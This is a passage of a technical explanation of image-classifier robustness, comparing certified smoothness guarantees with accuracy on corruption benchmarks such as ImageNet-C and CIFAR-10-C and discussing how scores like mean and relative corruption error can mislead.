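Murray proved the theory with a proof assistant, but the Python program that applies it has no such proof. The program could therefore contain errors, although it reproduced the verified certifier's results for exact arithmetic.

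Floating-point arithmetic doesn't rule out robustness in principle. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) constructs networks with extra terms that cancel the accumulated rounding errors, so their outputs exactly equal the intended values. This shows that suitable weights exist, but ordinary training isn't designed to find them.

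## Smoothness compared with accuracy on fixed corruptions

Fog, snow and blur usually change an image far more than rounding does, so a certified radius rarely covers them. Researchers test a classifier on such changes by measuring its accuracy on a fixed set of altered images.

### The benchmark and its two scores

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images. The corruptions are three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four blurs (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four effects of weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital distortions (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each has five severity levels, giving 75 altered copies of the validation set. CIFAR-10-C is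 a smaller version made from CIFAR-10. The benchmark is meant to measure how networks handle unfamiliar distortions, so its rules discourage training on the 15 corruptions.

Let E(s, c) be a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(s, c) that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The corruption error is

CE(c) = (E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)) / (A(1, c) + … + A(5, c))

The mean corruption error is the average CE over the 15 corruptions, multiplied by 100. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower scores are better. CE divides by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions, such as fog, hide objects more than others. The relative version first subtracts each network's error on unaltered images from its errors on corrupted ones, so it measures how much accuracy the network loses to corruption.

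A network can do better than AlexNet on one score and worse on the other. ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, had a mean corruption error of 76.7 but a relative score of 105.0. It made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but the corruptions reduced its accuracy slightly more. Its error on unaltered images was 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet on corrupted images came mostly from better accuracy on unaltered images. ResNeXt-50, a related design with an error of 22.9% on unaltered images, had a mean corruption error of 68.2 and a relative score of 88.6, so networks with similar accuracy on unaltered images can still differ in robustness.

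A classifier can have a good relative score and still be inaccurate. One that gives every image the same class makes the same number of errors with and without corruption, so its relative score is 0, which is better than that of any useful network in the study.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured stability without using the correct classes. They made short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame, and counted how often the classifier's decision changes between frames. An 18-layer ResNet changed its decision in 15.6% of the steps in sequences that gradually rescale the image. A defence called adversarial logit pairing reduced such changes by 41% on small images, although stronger attacks had already defeated it, so a method can fail against an adversary and still help with ordinary disturbances.

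### An average over a list and a condition on a ball

For an input x with correct class y, the two kinds of robustness are

Corruption robustness: the average, over the listed corruptions c, of the probability that f(c(x)) = y

Adversarial robustness: the probability that f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ < r

(The printed formula in the benchmark paper uses one δ for all images. The usual definition, given here, lets δ differ between images.)

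Average error across corruptions can be low even when a network fails completely on one of them. For example, one that classifies every image correctly under 14 corruptions and none under the fifteenth has an average error of only 6.7%. Under the ball condition, by contrast, an image fails if even one δ is harmful.

But the ball is small compared with even a mild corruption. Adding 0.1 to every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image brightens it slightly, yet the change has an L2 norm of about 5.5, which is 39 times the common certified radius of 36/255. A network could therefore satisfy the ball condition at every test image and still misclassify all the brightened copies. It could also classify every image in the corruption benchmark correctly and fail against tiny adversarial changes, so neither property implies the other.

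### What errors in noise imply about the boundary

Gaussian noise provides a link between the two. For a flat boundary, the square-root rule for random changes also works in reverse, giving the L2 boundary distance D from an error rate. If noise with standard deviation σ on each number makes a share μ of an image's noisy copies cross the boundary, then

D = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the example of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, for which D is about 0.23.

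They checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used a multi-step attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error found was close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with larger distances than the formula predicts. However, an attack gives only an upper bound on the true distance.

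A related theorem holds for decision boundaries of any shape. If the error rate in noise, μ, is below 1/2, then at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With σ = 0.1, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error can exceed 0.5 only if fewer than about 3 in 10 million noisy images are errors. The theorem bounds distances from the noisy images, so it doesn't limit how far the original image is from the boundary.

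A large distance from the original image to the decision boundary doesn't guarantee few errors in noise. Ford and colleagues report that an adversarially trained MNIST network withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary one but did no better in noise. They attribute this to a boundary that is far from flat.

Noise tests can still expose a weak defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that only masked gradients, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. They therefore recommend checking claims of adversarial robustness with a corruption benchmark. Passing it would not prove robustness, because random noise rarely points in the most harmful directions.

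Accuracy under noise is also a poor predictor of accuracy under some other corruptions. Adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise both improved average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, but both greatly reduced accuracy under severe fog and contrast changes. At the highest severity of the contrast corruption, the adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one. On ImageNet, training with noise raised a network's accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% under Gaussian noise, but lowered it from 60.0% to 54.0% under fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% under contrast changes.

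### Six networks on CIFAR-10-C

Lassance and colleagues used the 15 corruptions to check whether α-robustness matches robustness in practice. The table gives their 2019 results. The stronger baseline appears to be the ordinarily trained counterpart of the adversarially trained network.

| Network | Error on unaltered images | Average error on corrupted images | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.9% | 31.6% | 100 |
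| Parseval | 10.2% | 30.5% | 103 |
| Laplacian | 13.2% | 31.3% | 92 |
| Adversarially trained | 12.8% | 18.8% | 30 |
| L2-nonexpansive | 20.9% | 28.5% | 39 |
| Stronger baseline | 5.0% | 24.4% | 98 |

The relative score divides a network's increase in error by that of the standard network. For the L2-nonexpansive network, it is

100 · (28.5 − 20.9) / (31.6 − 11.9) = 100 · 7.6 / 19.7 ≈ 39

This is a ratio of two averages, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich average 15 separate ratios, and the results can differ widely. Suppose two corruptions raise the standard network's error by 1 and 19 percentage points and another network's by 2 and 8. The ratio of the averages is 50%, but the average of the ratios is 121%.

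The L2-nonexpansive network makes more errors than the stronger baseline on corrupted images, 28.5% compared with 24.4%, and about four times as many on unaltered ones, so it would do worse on any mixture of the two. Its relative score makes it look much more robust, at 39 compared with 98, mainly because its accuracy is already lower on unaltered images and has less room to fall.

Compared with the stronger baseline, adversarial training lowered the error on corrupted images by 5.6 percentage points but raised the error on unaltered images by 7.8 points. The adversarially trained network therefore makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 58% of the images are corrupted in the way the benchmark assumes.

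The adversarially trained and L2-nonexpansive networks had the lowest α_lim plateaus and also the two lowest relative scores, which fits the definition. But if slope were unrelated to the score, the same two of five networks would still have the lowest scores one time in ten. The two also differ from the others in architecture or training data, and the α_lim curves leave out the stronger baseline. That network would have been a useful test because it makes fewer errors on corrupted images than every network except the adversarially trained one. The table can show that a low slope and a small loss of accuracy occur together in some networks, but not that one causes the other.

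### The Laplacian penalty, corruption by corruption

The 2021 study of Laplacian networks compared CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. It uses another score, the relative error inflation, which is the ratio of a network's error on corrupted images to its error on unaltered images, minus the same ratio for the standard network. Negative values are better. The average was −0.29 with the graph penalty, 0.29 with Parseval training and −0.35 with both.

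The Laplacian penalty improved the score, which divides error on corrupted images by error on unaltered ones, mainly by making the network worse on unaltered images. The average errors in the 2019 table give ratios of 31.6/11.9 = 2.66 for the standard network and 31.3/13.2 = 2.37 for the Laplacian one, a difference of about −0.28. If the Laplacian network had kept the standard network's 11.9% error on unaltered images, the difference would have been only about −0.03. Parseval training lowered both kinds of error, but its score was worse than the standard network's.

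The scores also vary widely between corruptions, which the average does not show. Rosar Kos Lassance's thesis gives the score for each corruption, along with the median cosine distance between the original images and their most severely corrupted versions. The table shows 11 of the 15 corruptions.

| Corruption | Relative error inflation with the graph penalty | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | −1.12 | 0.018 |
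| Shot noise | −0.86 | 0.016 |
| Frosted glass blur | −0.65 | 0.024 |
| Frost | −0.61 | 0.020 |
| Pixelation | −0.50 | 0.006 |
| JPEG compression | −0.50 | 0.003 |
| Defocus blur | −0.03 | 0.005 |
| Brightness | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| Impulse noise | 0.10 | 0.037 |
| Fog | 0.17 | 0.051 |
| Contrast | 0.40 | 0.057 |

Error under Gaussian noise fell by at least 4 percentage points, and by about 9 if the standard network's error was 50%. The score was −1.12, and the higher error on unaltered images could account for only about −0.83, even if the standard network had misclassified every noisy image. By the same arithmetic, error under the contrast corruption rose by more than 5 points. Error under defocus blur also rose slightly, although the score there is negative. The average error hardly changed because the decreases under noise and the increases elsewhere nearly cancelled.

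Lassance and colleagues attribute the failures on impulse noise, fog and contrast to distance. These corruptions have the three largest cosine distances, so the altered images may lie outside the radius r within which α-robustness limits the slope. Gaussian noise doesn't fit this explanation. Its cosine distance of 0.018 corresponds to noise about 19% as long as the image, roughly 40 times the common certified radius. These images are also far outside any small ball, yet the penalty helped most on them. Cosine distance is also an imperfect measure of how far an image moves, because halving every pixel value moves the image by half its length but leaves the cosine distance at zero.

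Another explanation is that smoothness conflicts with recognising faint images. Lowering the contrast moves every pixel towards the image's average brightness, so two images with the same average move closer together. If they are 0.2 apart in the L-infinity norm, they are 0.02 apart at a tenth of the contrast. A classifier that recognises both has to change its decision within that distance, so it can't keep its decision constant within 8/255 (about 0.03) of each. Fog also lowers contrast, so this would explain why the graph penalty, adversarial training and training with noise, which work in very different ways, all did worse on fog and contrast. But none of the studies tests this explanation directly, and it doesn't explain the result for impulse noise.

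The similarity-minimising loss from the thesis did better on this benchmark. Compared with cross-entropy, it lowered the mean corruption error on CIFAR-10 from 100 to 95.3 and the relative score from 100 to 90.3. Because the mean corruption error also fell, the improvement in the relative score doesn't come only from the slightly higher error on unaltered images.

### Corruptions that resemble the training images

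Training on altered images, known as data augmentation, can raise a benchmark score without making a network robust in general. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) give an example in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. Some of their training images consisted of several shifted copies laid over each other, which looks much like motion blur. Networks trained on these images did much better on motion blur, although none of the training images had it. Training with colour changes didn't help.

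To measure such similarity, they take an ordinary network's last hidden layer and record how far an alteration moves its values, averaged over a sample of images. This gives one list of numbers per alteration. The distance between a training method and a corruption is then

the smallest ‖v(a) − v(c)‖₂ over 100,000 alterations a drawn from the training method

where v(a) is the list for alteration a and v(c) the average list for the corruption. They use the smallest distance because a few similar examples are enough. In a test with training images altered by either impulse noise or motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

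They then trained CIFAR-10 networks with 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks usually did better on corruptions that resembled their training images. Brightness was an exception.

If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least similar to the original benchmark, while keeping the average difficulty for an ordinary network the same. The table gives the CIFAR-10 errors.

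| Training | Error on the original corruptions | Error on the dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.0% | 27.1% |
| AutoAugment | 19.4% | 21.0% |
| AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 23.8% |

AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, kept most of its advantage, while Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, lost about two thirds of its advantage. All the augmentation methods did worse on the new ImageNet corruptions, whereas five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent change. Results also depended heavily on individual corruptions. When two of the ten corruptions were left out, Patch Gaussian's ImageNet error was 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training.

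Mintun and colleagues compare the list of 15 corruptions to a very small dataset, since researchers can easily tune a method to so few examples. Mintun and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. The problem is still relevant, since *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes data augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness.

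This also affects the interpretation of the 2019 table. Adversarial training is a form of data augmentation, and its altered images may resemble some of the noise in the benchmark, so its low error on corrupted images could come from that similarity as well as from smoothness. The CIFAR-10 networks with the graph penalty were trained only on unaltered images, so their gain under Gaussian noise is better evidence that a change in the network's structure can help, although the gain is limited to some corruptions.

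### What a smoothness definition gains and loses

Unlike the sampled α_lim curves, a proven slope limit combined with the score gap covers every change inside the ball, including combinations that no one listed in advance.

Smoothness can also be estimated from training images alone, without knowing which corruptions will occur. The evidence is mixed on whether this estimate predicts accuracy on corrupted images. In the experiments on boundary thickness, networks whose scores changed more gradually across the boundary were more accurate on the 15 corruptions. The graph penalty, however, lowered the estimated slopes and left the average error on corrupted images almost the same.

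Slope limits also apply to individual layers, so they can help locate where a disturbance grows. *Suppress and Diversify* reports that features robust to Gaussian noise and fog are less common in deeper layers. This is consistent with the layers amplifying the disturbance, although a count of stable features doesn't measure slope.

A certified L-infinity radius also guarantees that the prediction stays the same when the input is rounded with a small enough step. None of the benchmark's 15 corruptions is plain pixel rounding, so a good score doesn't guarantee this.

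The L-infinity ball fits many other harmless changes poorly. Shifting an image of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel swaps black and white at every pixel. The change has L-infinity size 1, the largest possible, yet a person would hardly notice it. A ball large enough to include it would include every possible image, so no useful classifier could give the same label to everything in it. A benchmark of fixed corruptions can instead add shifted images to its list.

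A benchmark also avoids the choice of a norm and the problem of score scale, because error rates depend only on the decisions.

Measuring errors on a fixed list of corruptions is much easier than finding the worst perturbation in a ball. CIFAR-10-C requires only 750,000 classifications, 75 for each of 10,000 test images. However, details as small as the file format can change a benchmark score. The published ImageNet-C images are JPEG files, so each contains compression errors as well as the intended corruption. Ford and colleagues tested a network they had trained with noise on the most severe Gaussian noise. It was 57% accurate when they added the noise directly, but 10% accurate on the published files.
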